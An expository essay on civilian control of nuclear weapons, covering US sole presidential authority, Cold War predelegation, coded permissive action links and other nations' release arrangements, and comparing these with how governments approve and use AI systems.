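# Centralized nuclear release authority and dispersed decisions to use AI

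## What civilian control of a powerful technology requires

Civilian control of the military is the power of elected leaders, and the civilians they appoint, to decide what armed force is for and to ensure that the military obeys those decisions. Governments apply it most strictly to nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president may order their use. Decisions to use artificial intelligence (AI) are more dispersed. AI here means chiefly the large models that write text and code, interpret images and carry out tasks on a computer. Once a ministry or armed force approves an AI system, its soldiers, analysts and clerks decide for themselves what to do with it. Companies and private users also decide for themselves, mostly without asking any government.

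In a 2021 article, the political scientist Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn trace civilian authority over the military to the electorate, which chooses politicians and can remove them. Because this authority comes from voters and not from greater knowledge of war, civilians keep the right to decide even when they decide badly. Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, describes a nested delegation in which the public gives governing authority to a government, which gives a military the job of using force. It is difficult to keep armed forces strong enough to do whatever civilians ask and obedient enough to do nothing else.

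Civilian control requires that civilians have the institutions and authority to give orders, that they form those orders free of undue influence, and that the military carries them out. A country can go centuries without a coup and still fall short of this. The US president's sole authority over nuclear weapons clearly gives a civilian the formal authority. But *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that when one person decides, whoever supplies that person's information has enormous sway over the result. *The arsenal and the ballot box* goes further and holds that nuclear war is too fast and too destructive for any public to control adequately, whatever the procedure.

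### Authority, ability and custody

Legal authority to use a weapon, physical ability to use it and custody of it often go together and are easy to confuse. Release authority is the legal power to order a nuclear weapon's use. Ability is the means to make it explode on a target. Wellerstein (2025), a historian of nuclear secrecy, defines custody as physical and legal possession.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put American atomic bombs in the hands of a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and let the president direct their transfer to the armed forces. According to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, the act did not specify who could order their use. A later policy document partly filled that gap by making explicit that the Defense Department's possession of a weapon did not amount to permission to use it, as Wellerstein (2018)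 notes in *NSC agreed concepts regarding atomic weapons*.

Ukraine is the clearest case of a country that had nuclear weapons on its territory but could not fire them. More than 1,700 Soviet nuclear weapons remained there at independence in 1991. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance* recounts that the government took over administrative management of the nuclear forces and claimed to own the warheads, but NTI's *Ukraine* states categorically that it never had operational control. The crew of a British missile submarine, by contrast, has custody of its weapons and the ability to launch them, but must still wait for authority from the government. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), observes that the submarine carries all the information its crew needs to launch.

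With AI, the separation of custody, ability and authority depends on how the model reaches the user. A company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access keeps custody and can withdraw a customer's ability to use it. With an open-weight model, anybody can download and run the trained parameters. Whoever has a copy has custody and, with suitable hardware, the ability to use it, so the only remaining control is a law or an order that withholds authority.

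### Civilians as principals, armed forces as agents

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver treats civilian control as a case of the principal-agent problem, which economists use to study employers and employees. A principal delegates work to an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. The agent can "work", meaning do what the principal wants in the way the principal wants it, or "shirk". Even an officer who energetically pursues a goal the civilians did not choose is shirking, and so is one who exaggerates the cost of an operation to avoid it.

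Civilians choose how closely to monitor. The military then weighs how far its own preferences differ from theirs, how likely they are to catch it and how likely they are to do anything about it. In simplified form, let *g* be what the agent gains by shirking, *d* the chance of detection, *p* the chance that civilians punish what they detect, and *c* the cost of the punishment. The agent shirks when

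*g* > *d* × *p* × *c*.

Most principal-agent models assume that punishment is certain (*p* = 1). Feaver drops that assumption because armies have weapons, and attempts to discipline them have set off coups.

*Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) summarises Feaver's reading of the history. In 1951 an unpopular president, Harry Truman, dismissed a popular general, Douglas MacArthur, and for decades afterwards officers believed that punishment was likely. In the 1990s civilian and military preferences moved further apart, Bill Clinton's awkward standing with the armed forces made punishment look unlikely, and foot-dragging and leaks increased. The account is plausible, but it infers officers' expectations from their later behaviour, and Owens was using it to defend a sitting secretary of defense against his generals.

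The means of monitoring differ in cost and intrusiveness. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's model suits African democracies, lists them: civilians can narrow what they delegate, for example by writing the rules of engagement; screen the people they promote; rely on "fire alarms", outsiders such as journalists who notice misconduct; send "police patrols" of auditors and inspectors; or take the delegated power back. Punishments range from budget cuts and forced retirement to court martial. But Blankshain cites research by the political scientist Risa Brooks suggesting that heavy-handed oversight stifles the conversation civilians need to plan well. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) expect more tacit bargaining as technology lets civilians watch more closely and commanders see their autonomy shrink.

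One item on Feaver's list of what civilians want matters especially for AI. Civilians want to make the key decisions and to choose which decisions to leave to the military. Civilian control is therefore compatible with even very large-scale delegation, provided that civilians chose it and can reverse it. That condition fails if junior staff settle how an armed force uses AI because no civilian ever considered the matter, even if all the staff behave well.

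Feaver applies the theory only where the military accepts that it is the civilians' agent and that they may punish it. *Agency Theory* disputes this limit, arguing that regional bodies can monitor the military and impose sanctions where a government cannot, though it concedes that the African Union's action against Mauritania after the 2005 coup did not reverse the coup. For AI, the theory does not extend to private users. A soldier is an agent of the state, and a company under government contract is partly one, but a private user of a chatbot has not agreed to act on the state's behalf. A government can regulate that user but has no chain of command over them.

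### Assertive and delegative control

In his earlier book, *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver asks who should hold nuclear weapons from day to day. Under assertive control, the military cannot use a weapon until civilians hand over the bomb itself, a component or a code. Under delegative control, the military already has everything it needs to use the weapon and relies on its orders to know when it may do so.

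The United States has moved between assertive and delegative control. Feaver dates the origin of assertive control to 1945–1947, its breach to 1950–1952 and the change to delegative control to 1953–1958. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, counts about 1,000 bombs in 1953, all but a few dozen of them held by the Atomic Energy Commission, and some 18,000 weapons by 1961. According to an official history in Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, written in 1961 for the White House, any concerted effort by the commission to invoke the principle of civilian control ended in the spring of 1956. Feaver nonetheless finds that assertive control resurged in 1959–1962, and the country went on to fit its weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from arming without the right code, which meant that civilians could regain control over the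 ability to use the weapons without regaining custody of them.

Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, uses what Feaver called the always/never dilemma to explain why a government might choose delegative control. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give the order, even after a surprise attack has cut their communications, and never to go off by accident or without permission. An assertive system fails safe, because a force that receives no order does nothing, but an enemy who knows this may try to kill the leadership first. A delegative system can still retaliate after such an attack, but it carries a greater risk that somebody fires without permission. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, count civilian control as a third demand that can conflict with the other two.

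In later work, Narang argues that every nuclear state eventually cedes the ability to use its weapons and that states differ mainly in when. Pakistan probably keeps tight central control in peacetime and would give it up early in a crisis, while China seems to wait until very late, perhaps until after a nuclear strike. Narang notes that these are inferences about closely guarded systems. Arceneaux tested Feaver's prediction that strong civilian control of the military would lead to delegative arrangements and found the opposite in India and Pakistan, where military intervention in politics went with a more delegative system. Two countries cannot settle the matter, but they give reason not to judge the health of civilian control by how a state controls its nuclear weapons.

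Tight control also has a drawback that applies directly to AI. *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver's 2017 testimony to the US Senate, describes a "paradox of control" in which tighter control gives subordinates a stronger incentive to find work-arounds that their superiors do not know about or understand. If nuclear crews did this, office workers whose employer bans a useful chatbot will very likely do it too.

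### Approving an AI system and deciding to use it

Using AI involves two decisions that a nuclear order combines into one. The first is a system approval, a decision that an organization may use a tool at all, as when a defence ministry's technology office clears a chatbot for the ministry's unclassified network. The second is a use decision, a decision to apply the approved tool to a particular task, as when a supply officer asks the chatbot which of ten depots most urgently needs spare parts. An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps for someone, can also make use decisions.

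A government also approves a nuclear weapon when it decides to build a warhead and put it into service, but the decision to fire it is separate. With AI, the approval is often the last decision that anyone senior makes, and one approval can cover every user on a network. In Feaver's terms, this is delegative control, in which standing rules replace a specific order.

Four questions make it possible to compare the two technologies without assuming that they work alike:

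- Who may authorize a use?
- What stops a use that nobody authorized?
- Who can see that the use happened?
- Who answers for it?

The first two requirements follow from the difference between authority and ability, and the others from the principal's need to detect and punish shirking. Answering for a use means owing an explanation to someone who can find out what happened and impose a consequence. The technologies differ most obviously in visibility. A nuclear explosion is hard to miss, whereas a request to a chatbot leaves a trace only if somebody keeps a record, and the record helps civilians only if somebody reads it.

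### Whether nuclear weapons are a fair comparison

Any nuclear detonation in war would be grave, while uses of AI range from drafting a memo to proposing a building as a target. A fair comparison matches decisions by their consequences: how many people could die, whether anybody could undo the result, and how much time there is to catch an error. By that standard, proposing a target belongs with decisions to use force and drafting a memo belongs with ordinary office software, even if an officer does both in the same program. Comparing one president's authority over nuclear use with millions of unsupervised AI uses therefore does not show that AI is out of control, because most of those uses may be memos.

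Approving an AI tool for wide use can also have greater consequences than a single decision to use it. A chatbot that misreads one date format does little harm in a single memo, but if a ministry clears it for everyone, the same error turns up in thousands of documents.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether nuclear history offers lessons for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons and describes critics' objections to them. Critics argue that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy. They add that software is hard to detect and changes quickly, that private firms lead AI development whereas states led the development of the bomb, and that there is no agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses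 on the AI Revolution*, accepts that the two technologies are alike in their worst outcomes but stresses that models spread at little cost once their parameters are public, and expects production to stay concentrated while use disperses.

Hatz replies that much of this literature does not depend on the two technologies being alike. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, and the early plans for international control of the atom make it possible to consider bold proposals. Even a nuclear method that would fail for AI is useful, because the reason it would fail shows what AI needs instead. For instance, many of the works conclude that a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, would struggle with software, and some of them focus instead on the physical chips that AI runs on. Feaver and Geers reason in the same way about cyber weapons. They ask whether commanders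 should have advance permission to launch cyberattacks, as some once had for nuclear weapons, and find that the comparison fails because cyberattackers are hard to identify and the damage is usually smaller. They conclude from these differences that any advance permission will probably cover only defence.

The reply is sound but limited, and the sample favours it. Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear experience, so they were likely to find some. The works also deal mainly with the early history of the technology, rivalry between states, international agreements and domestic safety rules. They barely cover the chain of command inside a single government, which decides who may use what.

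The difficulty of detecting AI software is a serious problem for a treaty between rivals, but a much smaller one for a defence ministry, which owns its networks and can log what its staff do on them. AI's generality, however, is a bigger problem for the ministry. Diplomats can negotiate over a few dangerous capabilities and ignore the rest, but a ministry has to decide, for every office that wants the tool, which of its many uses deserve a senior official's time.

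## Giving an order to use a nuclear weapon

No statute expressly gives the US president the power to order a nuclear strike. The president's sole authority grew out of a general's handwritten note in 1945, a 1946 law about custody and a 1948 government policy, and presidents have kept it since. In 1962 John F. Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister that he saw no logical reason why the decision should be the president's, but that history "had given him this power."

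### How the president came to hold the authority

*All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's history for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the order to bomb Hiroshima to General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project. Groves drafted a directive in July 1945, and the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it. It told bomber crews to attack one of four listed cities as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed, and to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. President Harry Truman did not issue the order, but he knew of the plan and let it go ahead. Groves later described the president's part as "one of noninterference".

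On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Japan had offered to surrender that morning, and Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. His order took the decision away from the commanders, but it applied only to that war.

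The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave civilians custody of the bombs but did not specify who could order their use, although Truman maintained in 1950 that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atomic bomb". The bombs had no locks, so anyone holding one could set it off. Truman controlled their use by not handing them to the military, as Wellerstein explains in *NC3 Decision Making* (2019), so the gap in the law hardly mattered at first.

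During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, the US government had to settle who could order the use of an atomic bomb. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, wanted the military to hold the bombs, and President Truman replied that he did not propose to let "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop one. That September the National Security Council, a committee of the president's senior advisers, adopted NSC-30, which says the president decides on the use of atomic weapons in war "when he considers such decision to be required".

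NSC-30 established who decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but not the grounds for the decision, the procedure, or who should be consulted. It was executive policy, and Congress had never voted on it. Wellerstein regards the constitutional arguments for sole presidential authority as later justifications of an existing practice. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war, and it is not obvious which power covers a nuclear strike.

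Truman also refused to share the decision with allies. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington in 1950 after Truman said publicly that he was considering atomic weapons in Korea. Attlee wanted a written promise of consultation but got only a statement that Truman wished to keep him informed. Britain obtained a formal agreement on joint decisions in 1958, but consultation under it depended on the circumstances at the time.

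Truman wanted sole authority in order to keep generals from using the bomb. The rule has barely changed, but its purpose is now almost the opposite. Knight-Boyle observes that the usual argument for it today is that one person can order retaliation quickly.

### From warning to launch

Peter Feaver distinguishes occasions when the military wakes the president, because missiles seem to be on their way, from occasions when the president wakes the military. Planners designed the procedure mainly for an incoming attack, and their work begins long before one. Each president issues or keeps guidance on what nuclear weapons are meant to achieve. The Pentagon turns it into detailed instructions, and staff at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, choose targets and match weapons to them while lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. Knight-Boyle describes what would then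 happen in an attack:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once and send the data to warning centres and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars can confirm the missile's path about ten minutes after launch. According to Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, a missile from Russia takes roughly thirty minutes to reach the continental United States.
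2. Progressively more senior officials join an emergency conference. In a massive surprise attack the officer in charge would probably bring in the president immediately, perhaps only minutes after the launch. The head of Strategic Command would explain the options, and the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could advise.
3. A military aide who is always near the president opens a briefcase of about 40 pounds, known as the "football". It holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strikes, which a former aide likened to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can choose one, ask for something else or do nothing. Planners can put together a small new strike fairly quickly, but not one that needs hundreds of weapons.
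4. The command center challenges the president to prove his identity, and he answers with a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit". This code does not unlock or launch anything.
5. The command center converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Sending it takes about a minute.
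6. Launch crews compare the message with codes that they keep in locked safes. Land-based missiles could fire about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Nobody can recall a missile or disarm it in flight.

Outside experts estimate that a president who wants to launch before enemy missiles land would have less than ten minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan wrote that he would have had six minutes, and wondered how anyone could apply reason in that time. Dumbacher points out that a president may instead "ride out" the attack, accepting terrible losses, and retaliate with the forces that survive. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that the United States did not have to rely on launching under attack.

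If the president contacts the military first about using nuclear weapons, the steps are much the same, but nobody has to hurry. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers at the command center would probably ask the president for his reasons and call other senior officials into a conference.

### Who can advise, transmit and refuse

The president need not consult anyone and may give the order even if every adviser objects. The secretary of defense does not have to approve the order or pass it on, though many people assume otherwise. Laws of 1958 and 1986 put the secretary in the normal chain of command, but the president can direct otherwise. William Perry, a former secretary, confirmed that the secretary's role in nuclear use is mainly advisory. The order must pass through senior officers, probably at the Pentagon's command center or Strategic Command,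 though Wellerstein finds the exact routes unclear.

These officers must refuse an illegal order. The law of armed conflict requires that an attack be militarily necessary, that it distinguish military targets from civilians, and that the harm to civilians be proportionate to the military gain. Kehler said he would have first asked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake, and would have wanted to talk with the president if they were not. In 2017 John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, said he would respond to an illegal order by offering the president alternatives (Insinna, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*, 2017).

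Refusal is a much weaker check than a veto. Military law punishes disobedience to a lawful order with up to five years' confinement in peacetime and up to death in wartime, so an officer who refuses risks that punishment unless a court later agrees that the order was unlawful. Only officers near the top know enough to judge that risk. A missile crew underground does not know why the order was given and must presume that it is legal. Even if some crews refused, their missiles could still be launched, because each squadron of 50 missiles has five two-person crews and only two crews need to turn their keys.

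Senior officials have twice tried to add an informal check. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, was so worried by Richard Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to come to him or Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if Trump gave such an order. Nobody would have had to obey Schlesinger or Milley. Milley's request also put a general between an elected president and the weapons, which is close to what Truman had wanted to prevent.

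### When commanders had permission in advance

For part of the Cold War, commanders could have used nuclear weapons without a new order from the president. Dwight Eisenhower began to predelegate authority in April 1956, when he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 also allowed certain senior commanders to authorize nuclear use in response to a major attack if they had no time or no means to contact the president.

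Eisenhower's reasons were practical. The United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to get an order from the White House to its forces. In 1956 he asked his advisers whether a field commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon at hand. But Eisenhower worried about giving commanders too much latitude, and he helped draft and review the instructions.

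Kennedy left these instructions in place. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had warned him within days of his inauguration that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian attack and could not reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". From 1957 to 1968, even more drastic standing orders, codenamed Furtherance, provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Lyndon Johnson revised them in October 1968, after every adviser at a meeting recommended it. Under the new orders, commanders were to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

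Predelegation then shrank slowly. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal authority apparently ended in 1992. It had allowed the head of North American air defence to use low-yield weapons under severe restrictions, after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Submarine crews who lost contact kept the technical ability to launch until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded controls. Kehler says officials gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications had also made predelegation less necessary. Much of the record is still secret, so the dates reflect only what the government has disclosed.

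Predelegation is the nuclear arrangement that most resembles approving an AI system for general use. In both cases, a senior person sets conditions once, and other people later judge whether a particular case meets them. Eisenhower's instructions covered a few commanders in an emergency that never happened, yet presidents took more than thirty years to withdraw them completely.

### Release authority in other countries

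Secrecy makes comparison difficult, and Wellerstein warns that even well-described systems may work differently in practice. The table shows the arrangements as he understood them in 2019.

| Country | Who may give the order | Whose agreement is also necessary |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Nobody's |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Nobody's |
| France | President | Head of the president's military staff, who reportedly holds half of the codes |
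| Russia | President, and possibly the defence minister or chief of the General Staff | One of the other two |
| China | Heads of two civilian committees | Each other's, though one man headed both |
| Israel | Prime minister | Defence minister, or another minister if the prime minister holds both posts |

A rule that two office-holders must agree does nothing once one person holds both offices. China and Israel both face this weakness but deal with it differently, and Israel appears to do so by bringing in another minister. In Russia, three officials carry briefcases they can use to authorize a strike, and at least two of them must act. Outsiders do not know whether the president has to be one of the two. If he does not, a minister and a general could in principle order a nuclear strike together. That arrangement would put a stronger check on the president but weaken civilian control.

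Britain has tried to remove all military discretion once the prime minister gives the order, but it also has to plan for an attack that destroys the government while a missile submarine is at sea. Each new prime minister therefore handwrites four identical letters, one for each submarine, and each commander keeps his in a safe. He opens it only if he concludes, after a series of checks, that the British state no longer functions and that he cannot reach anyone with authority. The government never publishes the contents, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, placing the submarine under an ally's command and leaving the choice to the commander. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

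A letter ordering the commander to retaliate would convey a civilian decision made in advance, while one that left the choice to him would delegate the decision when no civilian was left to overrule him. Only the prime minister knows what the letter says, so the public cannot tell how far Britain delegates the decision to use nuclear weapons.

*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares all nine nuclear states. It finds that countries with a prime minister, such as Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel, tend to expect a collective decision even where the law lets one person make it, while countries with a strong elected president tend to treat it as the president's own. Almost all nine claim to require two people somewhere in the process, but usually to carry out the order rather than to make it.

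### Control over the military but not over the president

The main criticism of sole authority is that it restrains the armed forces well but hardly restrains the president. Truman's system was based on the assumption that generals would be keener than politicians to use the bomb. Wellerstein thinks this was probably correct into the 1960s, when presidents several times held back more hawkish advisers. He now rarely hears of generals who want to make nuclear use normal, and the main worry has become the president. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority.

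Former officials think that a president's order to launch a nuclear strike for no reason, a scenario critics often imagine, would fail. Kehler finds it implausible that senior officers would simply comply, and Greg Weaver, formerly a senior planner for the Joint Chiefs, is not very worried about it either. Weaver worries instead about "the president being erratic in a war", when the president could give reasons for a strike. He argues that a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million American ones could count as proportionate, although the president's side would have to show that it would really have that effect. The officers judging the claim would probably have legal advice but would not be lawyers themselves, and they might have only minutes.

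Relying on these officers also undermines the principle that sole authority is supposed to protect. If the military is expected to stop a bad order, it shares the decision in practice. *Who Checks the President?* (Rasmussen and Kwan, 2026) argues that checking contentious policies is the job of elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public. Wellerstein asks those who trust a military veto why they do not make it formal. Anyone who finds an official veto for generals unacceptable should not be reassured by an unofficial one, and nobody can predict whether the generals would use it.

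### Proposals to limit the president

Sole authority is usually defended on grounds of speed and deterrence. Two people take longer to agree than one takes to decide, and an enemy who knew that two people had to agree might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one of them. Wellerstein answers that the requirement could lapse if the second person were unreachable. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that potential adversaries regard states that decide collectively as less credible. This finding is useful but not conclusive, because governments seldom reveal what they think of an enemy's resolve.

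Speed matters far less when the United States is considering using nuclear weapons first than when it is retaliating, so most proposals to involve other people in the decision apply only to first use. They differ in whom they would involve.

Some reformers would require at least one other official to agree to the order. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, proposed that the president should need the consent of whoever stands first and second in line to succeed, which usually means the vice president and the House speaker. If neither could be reached in time, the president would decide alone. Knight-Boyle doubts that any such veto would survive a constitutional challenge, and adds that the secretary of defense, a common choice for the role, is unelected and appointed by the president. The vice president and the speaker are both elected, but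 the constitutional objection would still apply to them.

Certification is a narrower requirement. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that the secretary of defense certify that the order is authentic and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except "under conditions of enemy attack". Representative Scott Peters introduced a bill in 2025 under which the secretary of defense would certify both for a first strike. In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Peters accepts that some critics will think the bill restricts the president too much and that others will think its exception for launch on warning makes it too weak. The second objection is strong, because the exception would apply to a president who launched because of a false alarm and started a nuclear war while believing that he was retaliating.

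Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want to require Congress to authorize any first strike. In a letter to Joe Biden that Markey's office released, they argued that there is no clearer act of war than using nuclear weapons first. The idea goes back at least to a bill that Representative Ron Dellums introduced in 1972. One advantage is that it gives the decision to an elected body that already has the power to declare war. Knight-Boyle objects that it does not deal properly with a war already under way, when limiting the commander in chief's choice of weapons could raise serious constitutional problems. Wellerstein suspects that such bills amount to bans on first use, because none of their supporters expects Congress to authorize a strike, but he notes that members of Congress are often more warlike than the president. He also asks whether a terrorist's bomb, or a single missile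 that failed in flight, would free the president from the restriction altogether.

Lewis and Tertrais prefer to require the president, if time permits, to consult at least the vice president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, none of whom could block the order. This would do little to slow the order or weaken deterrence, but it would not stop a determined president.

Other reformers want to give the president more time to decide, rather than involve more people in the decision. Perry and Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off alert and end the option of launching on warning. Weaver replies that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after technicians switch them off, and that in a crisis the United States and Russia might race to put their missiles back on alert. Dumbacher expects limits on first use to have a better chance than any limit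 on retaliation.

### Where reform stood in 2026

None of these proposals had become law by late 2026. Markey and Lieu reintroduced their bill in January 2025. The Senate version went to committee on 22 January, and BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, lists no later step. According to *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* (2026), congressional oversight has recently tended to focus on the details of weapons programmes rather than on what the weapons are for.

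The war with Iran made the issue urgent. In May, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argued that Trump showed many of the psychological characteristics that might lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. Official policy reserves them for "extreme circumstances" in defence of vital interests, but Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* points out that this is a statement of intent with no legal force. In September Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that his department was increasing the president's nuclear options, according to testimony published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026). The following month more than 200 groups asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Common Dreams, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear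 Attack on Iran*, 2026).

Congress did act on the war itself, but without lasting effect. In June both chambers passed a resolution to rein in the president on Iran, the first such measure to clear both. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) described it as symbolic. In November, after the Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections, the Senate rejected another attempt to limit his power to strike Iran, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* (2026).

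## Preventing nuclear use without an order

The rule that only the president may order a nuclear strike does not physically stop anyone else from carrying one out. To prevent that, the United States relies on coded locks, a requirement that two people act together, screening of the people who handle weapons, and records of where every weapon is. It developed the locks after it had placed nuclear weapons on its allies' bases.

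### American weapons on allied bases

By 1960 the United States was supplying nuclear weapons to NATO allies, whose own aircraft and missiles would carry them in a war. American law required the weapons to stay in American custody until war began. Late that year five members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. In a letter to the new president, John F. Kennedy, the committee warned of a "fictional" custody system and of particular problems at the Jupiter missile bases in Italy and Turkey (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961).

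*Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a State Department observer's account of a tour of ten sites, describes how custody worked at a Jupiter base. Three missiles stood upright with their warheads attached, ready to launch within fifteen minutes. The host country supplied the guards. The Americans were "custodians", who kept the warheads in sight and carried pistols only to protect themselves. An American officer in the launch van wore the keys that readied the missiles, and an allied officer kept a firing key in a safe. In principle neither country could launch alone, but this held only while the American officer was there to enforce it.

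The observer called American custody of the Jupiter warheads "essentially symbolic" and wrote that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to weapons already fitted to their aircraft and missiles. This judgement concerned what was physically possible and is not evidence that any ally intended to take the weapons. The Americans could not quickly take them back, since flying the Jupiter warheads out in an emergency would have taken about forty-five hours, even with enough cargo aircraft.

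### What Kennedy ordered in 1962

According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the options in May 1962. Wiesner listed four purposes that a lock might serve, in increasing order of difficulty:

- stopping a single deranged person;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
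- preventing American or allied forces from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle;
- making a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already gave some protection against a deranged individual. The available locks would strengthen that protection and deter troops from acting on their own in a crisis. They could not fully protect a stolen weapon, which would need some way to destroy itself if the thieves tried to bypass the lock.

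On 6 June 1962, Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM-160), which ordered locks for every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces. This was the broadest of five options whose costs Wiesner had estimated. It was expected to cost about $23 million, and installation was due to finish in August 1964.

Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock that opened when it received a preset number. On bombs that could not easily take one, technicians would fit a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part the bomb needed in order to work. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would go into safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no device for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that was the most exposed to capture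 because troops might take it close to the front.

Historians disagree about whom the locks were meant to stop. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the public record on them, argues in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that they were meant to protect weapons from capture and "had nothing to do with our own launch officers". Allies and invaders were probably the main political worry, but Wiesner's list explicitly includes misuse by American forces.

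Bellovin also explains why the Pentagon came to like the idea of locks. NATO could not defend the West German frontier against a massive armoured attack without nuclear weapons near the front, where the enemy might overrun them or a desperate junior officer might fire one. Locks let the army keep weapons there at less risk. They tightened control over each weapon and also made it easier to spread weapons more widely.

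### How a coded lock works

A permissive action link keeps open a switch in the circuits that arm a weapon. In outline, the lock works as follows:

1. A headquarters that holds the code sends it to the unit with the weapon.
2. The crew enters the code through a panel or a portable device, or on some aircraft from the cockpit.
3. If the code is right, the switch closes and the crew can go on to arm the weapon.
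4. If it is wrong, the switch stays open. Later models count the failures and disable the weapon after too many, and it must then go back to the factory.

The limit on attempts matters because the codes are short. A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the lock allowed ten attempts, for example, a thief would have a one in 100,000 chance of guessing the code. Without a limit, the thief could try every value.

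A thief might also try to bypass the lock and reach the parts behind it. Some weapons therefore have an active protection system, which senses the attempt and automatically damages critical components. Some have a command disablement system, which lets troops make a weapon inoperable if they are about to lose it.

Codes do not protect against accidents such as fires or lightning strikes, so modern American warheads also isolate their firing circuits behind two switches called stronglinks. One closes only when a person enters a distinctive signal, and the other only when sensors detect the motion of a real flight to a target. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, requires that the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident not exceed one in a million. Engineers can meet that limit with two switches that each fail one time in a thousand, provided that the same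 fault does not defeat both. This is why the switches respond to different signals.

Officials accept that the locks may only delay unauthorized use. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) defines use control as measures that allow timely authorized use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation. The length of the delay is secret. The department also wants research into weapons that would have to be remanufactured before anyone could use them without authority. Until such weapons exist, guards may have to recover a weapon before someone defeats its lock.

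### Who holds the codes

A lock gives control to whoever has the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code, including the American officer stationed beside the weapon. Giving it to that officer would keep the weapon as ready for use as it was without the lock, but a rogue officer or an attacker would find the code and the weapon in the same place. If a distant headquarters holds the code, the weapon is safer from misuse but more likely to be unusable when war cuts communications.

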